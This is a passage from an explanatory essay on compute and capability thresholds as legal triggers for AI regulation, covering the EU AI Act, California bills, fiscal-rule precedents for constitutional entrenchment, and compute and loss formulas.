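# Capability and autonomy thresholds as legal triggers for AI: defining and verifying a sustained breach

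## What a capability trigger is, with the EU's as the example

A capability trigger is a legal rule that brings a duty, a limit or an emergency power into force once someone finds that an AI system has reached a stated level of ability. Because ability is hard to measure, most of the triggers that governments have written are based on the amount of computation used to train the system, which is easier to measure. The first of these was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article. The most detailed trigger in force is the rule for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

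Drink-driving law works much the same way. Legislators want to keep impaired drivers off the road, but impairment varies between drinkers, so the law sets a limit on blood alcohol concentration. Legislators accept that some drivers under the limit are dangerous and some over it are not, because a police officer can check the limit with an instrument.

A complete trigger has seven parts:

- the quantity, which is whatever somebody measures: training compute, a test score, a degree of autonomy;
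- the threshold, the value of that quantity at which the rule applies;
- the test of persistence, which fixes how long, how often or with what statistical confidence the reading must exceed the threshold (an exceedance that passes is a sustained breach);
- the measurer, who takes the reading;
- the check, by which somebody else confirms it;
- the consequence, meaning the duty, limit or power that comes into force;
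- the exit, the way a system or its developer leaves the status again.

Drafters can leave out part of a trigger on purpose. Drink-driving law, for example, has no test of persistence because one reading over the limit is enough. If drafters leave a part out by oversight, a court or regulator has to supply it later.

### Compute, benchmarks, capability and autonomy

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second without pause, would perform 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days.

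Most of that work happens in pretraining, when the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller, more specific datasets, which takes far less computation but can still make it much more capable. Once the model is in use, each answer takes more computation, called inference compute.

More training compute, with more data and a larger model to match, lowers the model's error in predicting material it has not seen, and the relation is smooth enough for researchers to describe it with formulas called scaling laws. Lower error tends to bring more capability, which is what a system can do when someone competently prompts, equips and tests it, but capability increases unevenly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic problems, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2×10^22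 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an almost-right answer. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that all-or-nothing scoring is often the kind that matters, since a sum is either right or wrong. Whichever side is right, compute ranks models roughly by general ability but is a poor guide to whether a particular model can do a particular dangerous thing.

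A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, measures capability more directly. For instance, the Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. An index combines many such measurements into a single number.

Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction or approval. The word covers both what a system could do alone and what its operator allows it to do alone, and a statute has to distinguish the two. A model able to run a week-long software project may be deployed in a chat window where it can only answer questions, while a much weaker model may have control of a company's payment system. Testing can establish what a system could do alone, but what it is allowed to do alone depends on its permissions and tools, which an operator can change in an afternoon.

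### How a model enters the EU's category

The AI Act puts duties on providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and place them on the market. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. Models with systemic risk are a much smaller subset. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 (copy in PPC Land, 2025) describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models and capable of a significant impact on the EU market.

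Article 51 places a model in the class if it meets either of two conditions. In the text as of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces, the first is that the model has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with appropriate technical tools that include benchmarks. The second is that the Commission decides the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The law presumes high-impact capabilities when the cumulative computation used for training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so this threshold serves as evidence that a model meets the first condition.

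The legal test is therefore capability, which the compute figure only approximates. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It treats training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do (European Commission, *Recital 111*). The definition is relative and shifts whenever a better model appears, while the 10^25 figure changes only by amendment. Under Article 51, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that matched the best in the world would still meet the legal test, although no one could tell that from its training compute.

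Under Recital 111, the count includes the computation used for all activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (machine-generated training material). Published estimates typically cover only the final pretraining run, and the field has no agreed standard for what to count. A provider whose final pretraining run used 9×10^24 FLOP could well be over the legal threshold once its other activities are included.

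The EU's count stops at deployment, so it excludes computation that a provider's customers pay for after release. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, Ansari (2026) objects that the rule does not address inference. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might need only 10^24 in another that samples many answers or reasons for longer before replying.

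### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The provider counts its own training compute. Under Article 52 (European Commission, *Article 52*), it must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks after its model meets the capability test or after it becomes clear that the model will. Developers allocate chips to a large training run well in advance, and the law firm Pinsent Masons concludes from the Act's recitals that providers should know they will cross the compute threshold before they finish the model. The duty to notify can therefore arise during training. This is one advantage of measuring compute, since benchmarks can't be run on a model that doesn't exist yet.

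Along with the notification, the provider may argue that its model should not be classified as presenting systemic risk. It must show, with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it must reject them and the classification stands. This makes the rule a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the law draws from a fact unless the affected party proves otherwise, and the burden of proof lies wholly on the provider. Evidence that the model's computation was efficient or that it scores a little below the leading models may help, but the test in Article 52 is systemic risk, and the article does not define a score that would settle the matter. It also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

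The Commission may designate a model without any notification, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. The panel's members took up their appointments in June 2026, and at a meeting on 23 November they were still scoping their first work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, according to the Commission's news item *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

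Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for designation. Three, as worded in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, concern what went into the model: its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), the quality or size of its data, and its training compute, which the Commission may also infer from estimated cost, time or energy use. The other four, as listed at artificialintelligenceact.eu, cover the model's types of input and output, its benchmarks and evaluations, its reach among businesses, and its number of registered end-users.

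Annex XIII lists autonomy under benchmarks and evaluations, beside scalability and the tools the model has access to. This placement suggests that the drafters meant what a model can do on its own, though its access to tools depends just as much on what an operator permits. The Annex gives autonomy no scale or value, so it offers no wording to copy for someone writing an autonomy threshold. Its only specific number is for reach. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

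### Persistence, checking and exit in the EU rule

The EU's presumption has no test of persistence, the only one of the seven parts it lacks entirely. Cumulative training compute cannot fall, so a model that crosses 10^25 FLOP stays above it, and requiring it to do so for ninety days would only postpone the duty. The provider's estimate may be wrong, but the check is the part that addresses that.

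Unlike compute, a capability score can drop when testers change the prompt, withdraw a tool or simply run the test again, and an update can change what the model does from one month to the next. A law that replaces compute with a score therefore has to address how long a breach must last, a question the EU could skip by using compute. The EU's designation route already raises this question, because evaluation results can vary and the number of end-users can fall. Neither Article 52 nor Annex XIII specifies how long those measures must stay at a given level, which leaves the matter to the Commission's discretion.

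Providers do the measuring, and they have the most to lose from a high reading. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained of this in an open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They want the EU to build its own capacity to verify what providers declare about compute use and evaluation results. A study for the Commission's research centre, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, compares two ways of estimating training compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters, and examines the harder problem of undeclared training runs.

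The Commission can still act in the meantime. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request information and access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes talks with providers as the Commission's first choice, with these powers in reserve. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such requests can test a figure that a provider has declared, but they are less useful for finding a model whose provider has declared nothing.

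Crossing the threshold by itself triggers comparatively mild duties. The provider must assess and mitigate its model's systemic risks, and the Commission must keep a public list of models in the class, subject to trade secret protection. The fines and withdrawals apply only if the provider fails to comply. The rule does not stop a training run because the total has passed 10^25.

How a model can leave the systemic-risk category depends on how it entered. If the Commission designated the model, the provider may request reassessment after six months, giving objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission says no, the provider may ask again after another six months. Article 52 provides for no such request when a model was classified through the compute presumption, only for an objection submitted with the provider's notification. Because the model's cumulative training compute cannot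 fall, only a higher threshold would put the model back below it.

### Where the update of the 10^25 figure stands

EU legislators expected the number to become outdated. Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts that amend the thresholds when necessary and supplement them with benchmarks and indicators. A delegated act lets the Commission change non-essential elements of a law under a power granted by that law, so the number can change without a new statute.

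The threshold has not changed so far. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on an update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the news service MLex. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare their own firms, and experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported a revision. In February 2026 an internal Commission note included a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, while work on the systemic-risk criteria had slipped down the list, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the figure within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold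 a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 incorporates the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, and keeps 10^25. Ansari listed the same figure as in force in September. No delegated act appears to have replaced it by early December.

An "outdated" threshold can be too low or too high. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports estimates that better algorithms have contributed the equivalent of doubling training budgets about every nine months. If that rate held, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP when the Act entered into force in August 2024 would take little more than 10^24 by December 2026, and a regulator worried about a fixed level of danger should lower the threshold. But the compute used to train notable models also grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. With that kind of growth, more and more models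 cross a fixed threshold even as they fall behind the leaders, so a regulator who wants to cover only the leaders should raise it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. Its concern with systemic risk does not obviously favour this, because a model does not become harmless when a better one overtakes it.

The Commission could also rely less on compute. Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies* proposes identifying high-impact capabilities from a diverse set of benchmarks, using principal components analysis, a statistical method that condenses many correlated scores into a few numbers. It is one of six studies that the European Commission (2025) expected to inform its work under the Act. Adopting the proposal would bring what is measured closer to the legal test, but the readings could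 fall as well as rise.

### Other triggers, in force and proposed

Outside the EU, the triggers with a published number also count training compute. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, kept the 10^26 threshold from the revoked executive order. AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would revise SB 53 and lower the threshold to 10^25, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the new Californian bills by a writer who supports them. France and Germany consider that number too low. The consequences of crossing the threshold would also become much heavier, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes them.

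| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Quantity and threshold | What it sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the federal government |
| California SB 53 (2025) | In force | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Published safety framework, incident reports |
| California AB 1 | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Training compute, with the threshold at 10^25 FLOP | Risk assessment before internal use or release, state-assigned evaluators, possible emergency suspension |
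| California SB 27 | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Computing resources spent on frontier AI research, with limits for the state to set | Monthly reports, possible limits on research compute and internal use |

SB 27 departs from the pattern because it would measure how a developer divides its computing resources, not only how much went into a model. *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares California's frontier AI measures with those of New York and Illinois. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3×10^25 operations, and as a derivative of the original below that. Any trigger that attaches to "a model" needs a rule like this, because developers keep modifying their models after the first training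 run.

A trigger is constitutional when it is in a constitution, treaty or founding charter that ordinary lawmaking cannot change. None of the triggers in the table is constitutional. The AI Act is EU legislation, which ranks below the EU's treaties. President Trump revoked the executive order when he took office. California's legislature can rewrite SB 53 by majority vote, and a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. The European Commission can change the number in the EU's trigger by delegated act without changing the rest of the rule.

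## Deciding what goes in the constitution and what in ordinary law

Drafters entrench a rule, so that an ordinary legislative majority cannot change it, when they expect later lawmakers to want to repeal it just when it binds. An AI threshold would bind when a developer had already spent billions on a training run, or when a government feared that a rival state was ahead. A parliament under that pressure could raise a statutory threshold in a week, but it would usually need a two-thirds majority, and in some countries a referendum as well, to raise a constitutional one.

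The drawback of entrenching a number is that it stays in force after it becomes outdated, and AI measures become outdated quickly. If algorithms keep improving at the rate reported in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months and falls tenfold in about thirty months. The article recommends pairing any compute threshold with a mechanism for updating it, but a number in a constitution can be updated only by constitutional amendment.

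There is no constitutional AI threshold to study, so the evidence on how numerical limits work once entrenched comes from public finance. A debt limit is a ratio of debt to GDP, and inflation raises both over time, so a figure chosen in the 1990s still means roughly what it did then. A compute threshold would be harder to keep meaningful because a FLOP count has no comparable denominator.

### Poland's debt limit

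Article 216(5) of Poland's constitution forbids the state to take on loans or give guarantees that would push national public debt above three-fifths of annual GDP. The next sentence leaves the method of calculating both debt and GDP to statute, according to the translation in the Polish Senate's *Public Finances*. The article has no exception for emergencies.

The statute is the Public Finance Act of 2009. The legal scholar Wantoch-Rekowski (2023) points out that it also contains the procedures that apply as debt rises. The Polish Ministry of Finance's *The Public Finance Sector Debt Management Strategy in the years 2026-2029* (2025) describes these procedures. Once debt passes 55% of GDP, the government must propose a budget that has no deficit or lowers the ratio of State Treasury debt to GDP. It must also freeze public-sector pay and hold pension increases to inflation. At 60%, local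 governments must balance their budgets and public bodies may not issue new guarantees. Each year's debt ratio determines which rules apply to the budget two years later.

Whether a liability counts as public debt depends on who owes it. According to *Public debt*, a definition published by Poland's statistics office, GUS, the Act covers securities, loans, deposits and overdue bills, but only those owed by bodies on a closed list. The list excludes banks and companies, so the Act does not cover funds that the government sets up inside Bank Gospodarstwa Krajowego (BGK), the state development bank. The EU's definition instead covers any body that the government controls and that does not fund itself through market sales, so it includes the BGK funds.

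The two definitions used to give similar results. In 2019 debt was 43.6% of GDP by the Polish definition and 46.0% by the EU's, according to an earlier Polish government debt strategy. After the pandemic and then the war in Ukraine began, governments paid for much of the response through funds at BGK. By June 2025 the COVID-19 Response Fund accounted for more than half of the difference, according to the finance ministry. Notes from Poland's *Poland's public debt passes EU's 60% of GDP limit for first time* (2026) puts debt in the first quarter of 2026 at 61.6% of GDP by the EU definition and 50.6% by the Polish one. Parkiet's *Moody's ostrzega Polskę* (2026) calculates that the draft budget for 2027 implies a gap between the two definitions of 13.6% of GDP, or nearly 600 billion zloty.

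Poland has thus kept the number but loosened the limit through the definition of debt. Parliament hardly needed to rewrite the definition, because governments could borrow through bodies it did not cover. Part of the gap has more ordinary causes, such as an older road-building fund and state railway infrastructure. The pandemic and the war were also real emergencies, and because the constitutional article has no emergency exception, governments used the definition of debt to get around the limit instead.

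The 60% limit still has some force. The finance minister expects debt by the Polish definition to peak at 59.2% of GDP in 2029, according to Teraz.sk's *Domaňski* (2026). A forecast so close to the limit suggests that the government takes it seriously, but the government may also have chosen assumptions that keep the forecast below it. The ministry's 2025 strategy assumed that public bodies would spend less than their budgets allowed. Without that assumption, the strategy would most likely have shown a breach, according to XYZ's *Poland's debt trajectory crosses a line*.

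The 55% threshold's procedures also do not apply if debt is at or below 55% after the ministry recalculates it at average exchange rates and subtracts cash already raised for the following year. Wojciechowski (2026), in *To już ten moment. Mamy ostatni rok na zahamowanie długu*, reports that the ministry forecasts an adjusted figure of 54.8% for 2027. Wojciechowski, a former finance minister, notes that parliament could change or abolish the 55% threshold by ordinary statute, but not the 60% limit.

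The constitution does little to stop governments from borrowing outside the definition, but lenders may. The rating agency Moody's cut Poland's credit rating in September 2026 and warned against changing either limit or moving more debt outside them. Even so, Janusz Jankowiak, an economist quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Dług Polski zbliża się do granicy* (2026), expects the next government to do that, whoever forms it. Lenders can react because the EU publishes a second figure that Poland's parliament does not control. An AI trigger would have no lenders to react to such changes, and it would have a second figure only if the drafters required one.

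A compute threshold can be weakened in the same way. If a constitution set it at 10^26 FLOP but left the counting method to statute, a later majority could keep that number and count only the final pretraining run. It could also leave out the computation an affiliated company used to make synthetic data, or the computation a model uses after release.

### Germany's debt brake and its emergency exception

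A 2009 amendment to Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, limits federal borrowing. This "debt brake" allows a structural deficit (one adjusted for the business cycle) of up to 0.35% of GDP. Article 115 puts that limit in the constitution and leaves the method of adjustment to a federal statute.

It also allows the Bundestag (the lower house) to vote to exceed the limit in a natural disaster, or in an unusual emergency that is beyond the state's control and seriously strains its finances. The vote needs a majority of all members, not just of those present, and must come with a repayment plan.

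The Bundestag used this exception during the pandemic. At the end of 2021 the government still had 60 billion euros of permitted borrowing that it had not used. In early 2022 the Bundestag moved that sum into a climate fund for later years, through a supplementary budget for 2021. The Federal Constitutional Court declared this budget void on 15 November 2023. It held that the legislature had not adequately explained how the spending responded to the pandemic, that the government could not save borrowing permitted for one year's emergency for use in later years, and that the Bundestag had passed the budget too late, after 2021 was over.

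The term "unusual emergency" is vague, but the court could enforce it because the exception required a public decision for a particular year and purpose. A Polish court asked to rule on the BGK funds would have less to base its ruling on, since the constitution requires parliament to define debt.

In March 2025 Germany amended its debt brake by two-thirds majorities in both chambers. Defence and certain other security spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts towards the limit, and neither does a new 500-billion-euro fund for infrastructure and climate protection. The federal states, which previously could run no structural deficit, may now together borrow up to 0.35% of GDP. Germany kept the federal limit at 0.35% and changed what counts towards it, as Poland did with its own limit, but Germany had to do so openly and with opposition votes.

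The change took about three weeks from announcement to entry into force, so a constitutional amendment can be quick if it has the votes. The parties negotiating to form the next government put the amendment to the outgoing Bundestag because the AfD and the Left, which were outside the coalition talks, would together hold more than a third of the seats in the new one, enough to block it.

### The EU's 3% and 60%

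The EU's treaties require member states to avoid excessive deficits. A protocol to the treaties sets the reference values at 3% of GDP for the annual deficit and 60% for debt. National governments, voting unanimously in the Council, can replace the protocol without the full procedure for treaty change. The numbers are therefore harder to change than a statute but easier to change than the treaties themselves.

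Article 126 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU allows a deficit above 3% if the excess is "exceptional and temporary" and the deficit remains close to 3%, or if the deficit has fallen substantially and continuously to a level close to 3%. The debt ratio may exceed 60% if it is shrinking towards that figure at a satisfactory pace. These are tests of persistence, which the AI Act's compute presumption lacks.

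The treaty leaves the detail of "exceptional" and "temporary" to ordinary EU legislation, and most of the stretching has happened there. A 1997 regulation normally required a fall in GDP of at least 2% before a downturn counted as exceptional. In November 2003 the Council suspended the procedures against France and Germany, and the EU's Court of Justice annulled that decision the following year. In 2005 the Council rewrote the regulation so that any year of negative growth could qualify, as could a long period of very weak growth. (False deficit statistics are another way round the limit, and a matter of who does the measuring.)

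Poland shows how much leeway the lower-level rules allow today. It has been under the excessive deficit procedure since 2024. A government fiscal plan used an option in EU law to postpone most of the correction, with a cut of 0.25% of GDP in the first year and an average of just over 1% a year in the next three. The deficit then rose to 7.3% of GDP in 2025. XYZ's *A historic moment* reports that the EU has since temporarily relaxed the limit under the plan to allow for defence spending. The limits of 3% of GDP for deficits and 60% for debt have not changed since governments agreed them in the early 1990s.

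### Four ways to divide an AI trigger between the two levels

A drafter can entrench in the constitution the threshold number, the purpose, the procedure, or only a duty to legislate. The sample wordings below are for a licensing rule, but each could also introduce a duty to report or an emergency power.

| What the constitution fixes | Possible wording | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The number | "No one may train an AI system with more than 10^26 operations without a licence." | Poland's 60%, Germany's 0.35% |
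| The purpose | "No one may develop an AI system able to escape human control without a licence. The law shall set the threshold at which this duty applies." | The Polish central bank's responsibility for the value of the currency |
| The procedure and the measurer's independence | "An independent institute shall publish the threshold and the method of measurement every year. Parliament may reject them by a majority of all its members." | The appointment rules for Poland's monetary policy council |
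| A duty to legislate | "Statute shall regulate AI systems that endanger the public." | The sentence in Article 216(5) that leaves the calculation of debt to statute |

Suppose that when the text comes into force, a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training, and that thirty months later it takes 10^25.

Entrenching the number fails this test. Developers can now train models with the dangerous ability at a tenth of the threshold, without a licence. Lowering the threshold would take a two-thirds vote, just as raising it would, so a third of legislators can block the change even though the number is outdated.

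Drafters could fix the second problem by letting Parliament lower the threshold by ordinary statute but requiring a supermajority to raise it. Poland's 55% threshold is somewhat similar, since it is a stricter statutory limit set below the constitutional one. But if the threshold turns out to be too strict and catches hundreds of harmless models, it will be hard to relax.

They could also entrench a formula, for example one that halves the threshold every nine months. The formula passes the tenfold test only if it assumes the right rate of progress. If the compute needed for a given ability actually halves every eighteen months, the formula will have cut the threshold a hundredfold after five years, when it should have cut it tenfold. Poland's expenditure rule, a statutory formula that limits public spending, has a milder version of this fault. Lam, Adan and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning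 the Stabilizing Expenditure Rule to the European Union Fiscal Framework*, a report for the International Monetary Fund, criticise the rule for assuming stable long-term growth and letting small forecasting errors accumulate.

**Entrenching the purpose** works if whoever holds the delegated power uses it. A regulator can lower the threshold to 10^25 as soon as the evidence supports it, and the constitutional text stays accurate. But the regulator may leave the threshold unchanged, as the EU has so far done with its own 10^25 figure, or the legislature may define the quantity being measured so that nothing exceeds the threshold. To address inaction, the constitution could provide that the threshold changes to a stricter value unless the regulator has reviewed it within the past year.

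The interval between reviews matters more for AI thresholds than for public finance. Lam and colleagues advise Poland to review its expenditure rule every five to six years, partly to replace repeated ad hoc amendments and exemptions. If the compute needed for a given AI ability halves every nine months, it falls by a factor of about 100 between five-yearly reviews and about 2.5 between yearly ones.

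**Entrenching the procedure and the measurer's independence** also passes, since the institute publishes a new figure each year. It handles the Polish problem better, because the body that sets the number also controls the definition and gains nothing from a lax one. Article 227 of Poland's constitution, for example, makes the National Bank of Poland responsible for the value of the currency without setting an inflation figure. The bank's president serves for six years and may not belong to a political party. The president of the republic and each of the two chambers of parliament appoint equal numbers of members to the monetary policy council, which sets the aims of monetary policy each year.

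Article 227 also has a gap. It leaves the detailed rules for dismissing the bank's leaders to statute, so an ordinary majority could make those leaders easier to remove. For an AI institute, the constitution itself should state the grounds for dismissal. It should also guarantee a budget, because the institute needs money to run its tests.

**Entrenching only a duty to legislate** keeps specifics out of the constitution, so no change in compute can make the text obsolete, but the text also guarantees very little. The legislature may pass a weak statute or fail to update a good one. Courts can sometimes enforce such duties, but this can take years. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court found that the country's climate law did not specify emissions cuts after 2030 in enough detail, and gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to correct it. The ruling came about sixteen months after the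 law passed, and the deadline allowed another twenty-one. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every nine months, it would fall about seventeenfold over those 37 months.

For AI, it looks best to put a purpose and a procedure in the constitution and the number in ordinary law or an annex like the EU's protocol. The constitution should also define in broad terms what must be counted, such as "all computation that contributes to the system's abilities, whoever performs it", because in both Poland and Germany the definition changed while the number stayed the same. Three fiscal systems are a small sample, and none of them had to measure anything that changed as fast as AI.

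### Writing an emergency exception

An AI limit would need an exception too. A government facing a large cyberattack might want to use a model above the threshold to defend itself, and might not have time to amend the constitution. If there is no lawful way to exceed the limit, officials will probably look for an unlawful one or, as in Poland, for a gap in the definition.

Germany's exception for emergency borrowing suggests that an AI exception should require a recorded vote by a majority of all members of the legislature, a stated link between the emergency and the system that the government wants to build or use, and an expiry date. The Bundestag can plan to repay what it borrows, but there is no equivalent for a trained model, which its developer can copy and keep using after the emergency ends. An AI exception should therefore specify in advance whether the model must be deleted, stored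 securely or submitted for an ordinary licence when the exception expires.

Exceptions also tend to grow. Poland could suspend its expenditure rule under an escape clause, which parliament widened in 2020 to cover epidemics. In 2023 it added a separate provision for defence spending. Germany first made exceptions for temporary emergencies, and by 2025 it had permanently exempted much of its defence budget. Military AI is the obvious candidate for a similar exemption, so drafters who want the limit to cover armed forces should say so in the constitution.

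### Vagueness, legitimacy and delegation

One fair objection to a purpose clause is that a developer may not know whether a system is "able to escape human control". People should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids, and courts in many countries strike down penalties that rest on unclear wording. Drafters should therefore address the clause to the legislature or regulator, and attach penalties only to the number they publish. A developer would then have to comply with a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, counted by a published method. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a court may still have to decide whether the number serves the clause's purpose. Judges will tend to defer to experts on that question, but the German judgment shows that courts can at least check whether lawmakers gave reasons and followed the required steps.

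Entrenchment can also be criticized as undemocratic, because it lets one generation's supermajority bind later majorities. The objection is strongest against a fixed number, which would bind later voters to an earlier parliament's technical estimate. It is weaker against a procedure that lets the level of protection be decided each year, although an independent institute setting the threshold would still be an unelected body with power over a major industry. Poland's constitution requires the monetary policy council to report to the Sejm, the lower house. An AI institute could have the same duty, and parliament could have the power to reject its threshold. Rejection should require more than a simple majority, or the limit will be as easy to lift under pressure as an ordinary statute.

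The objection to delegation is that elected lawmakers should set the threshold themselves if it determines which companies need a licence. Legal systems already place conditions on such delegation. US courts ask whether Congress has given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Germany's Basic Law requires a statute to specify the content, purpose and scope of any power to make regulations, and the EU's treaties restrict delegated acts to the non-essential elements of a law. A bare power to "set a threshold" might fail these tests, but a power to set it at the lowest level of compute at which evaluators have found a listed ability would be more likely to pass.

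Delegation does not guarantee speed either. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader said US federal rulemaking usually takes 12 to 24 months, before any lawsuits. Another replied that Congress has passed bills within days in an emergency. If the appropriate threshold halves every nine months, a rule that takes 24 months to make would set it about six times too high by the time it came into force. A drafter who delegates the number should therefore set a short deadline for changing it and let a provisional figure apply during consultation and court challenges.

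## Choosing the quantity to measure

A regulator could base a threshold on the computation used to develop a model, the model's test results, the freedom its operator gives it, or the size of the company behind it. The quantities a regulator can know earliest tend to be the least directly related to the harm the law is meant to prevent.

### Training compute

For a language model of the usual design, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (N) times the number of tokens (D), the word fragments in which a model reads text:

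C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations the chips perform per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25. The run passed that threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would have used 6.6×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

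Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP with the active parameters and 6×10^25 with all of them. If a statute includes the formula without defining N, a court could put the same model's training compute at either a third of the EU's threshold or six times it.

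Regulators can also estimate compute from the number, speed and running time of the chips. Chips spend part of their running time waiting for data, so the estimate needs a utilisation rate, which usually only the developer knows.

A developer plans a model's parameter count and amount of training data in advance, so it can estimate compute before training starts, with little effort. It also can't easily reduce compute without making the model weaker. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend compute as an initial filter for deciding which models a regulator should examine. They would not normally use it to decide which safety measures a developer must take, because they consider it a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm.

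The formula covers only pretraining. Heim and Koessler would also leave out later training, although the EU's Recital 111 includes it. They argue that researchers derived the scaling laws from pretraining compute, and that other companies fine-tune the same model many times, so someone would have to keep remeasuring the total. They add that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of.

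That last argument has weakened. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 industry observers put the share of compute used after pretraining at 10 to 20%. Developers had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A compute count that omits these improvements may be only slightly too low and still miss much of what the model can do.

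Counting later training requires more definitions. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count computation twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether to count computation used for an experimental technique that achieved nothing. If a model keeps learning after release, all its use might qualify as training. A developer could also use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then train a successor that stays below it. Drafters can answer each of these questions, but two American states may answer them differently, so one state's law could cover a model that the other's does not.

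Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses at inference. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasons at length before it replies and does better on many tasks when it has longer to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047.

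Ansari lists four ways to get around a compute threshold, taken from earlier research: using extra inference, fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model. A law can address the last three by adding the compute that went into the borrowed models and parts to the new model's total. It can't do the same for inference, because the developer doesn't know before release how much computation users will buy.

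"Effective compute" is meant to correct for better algorithms. It is the computation that an older reference method would have needed to get the same result, so a run of 10^25 FLOP with a method four times as efficient counts as 4×10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler rate it a better proxy for risk than a plain count of operations, but much harder to measure. Someone has to establish how much more efficient the newer method is, and such methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

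### Pretraining loss

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average, over a test text of T tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it)

If a model gives each correct token a probability of one in seven, its loss L is ln 7, or about 1.95. Its perplexity is e^L, or 7, which is the same average uncertainty as choosing among seven equally likely tokens. A threshold written in either measure can be converted exactly into the other.

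Loss has some attractions for a regulator. The developer monitors it throughout training anyway, so it costs almost nothing extra. It is also predictable, since Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that, for the models they trained, loss closely followed the formula

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

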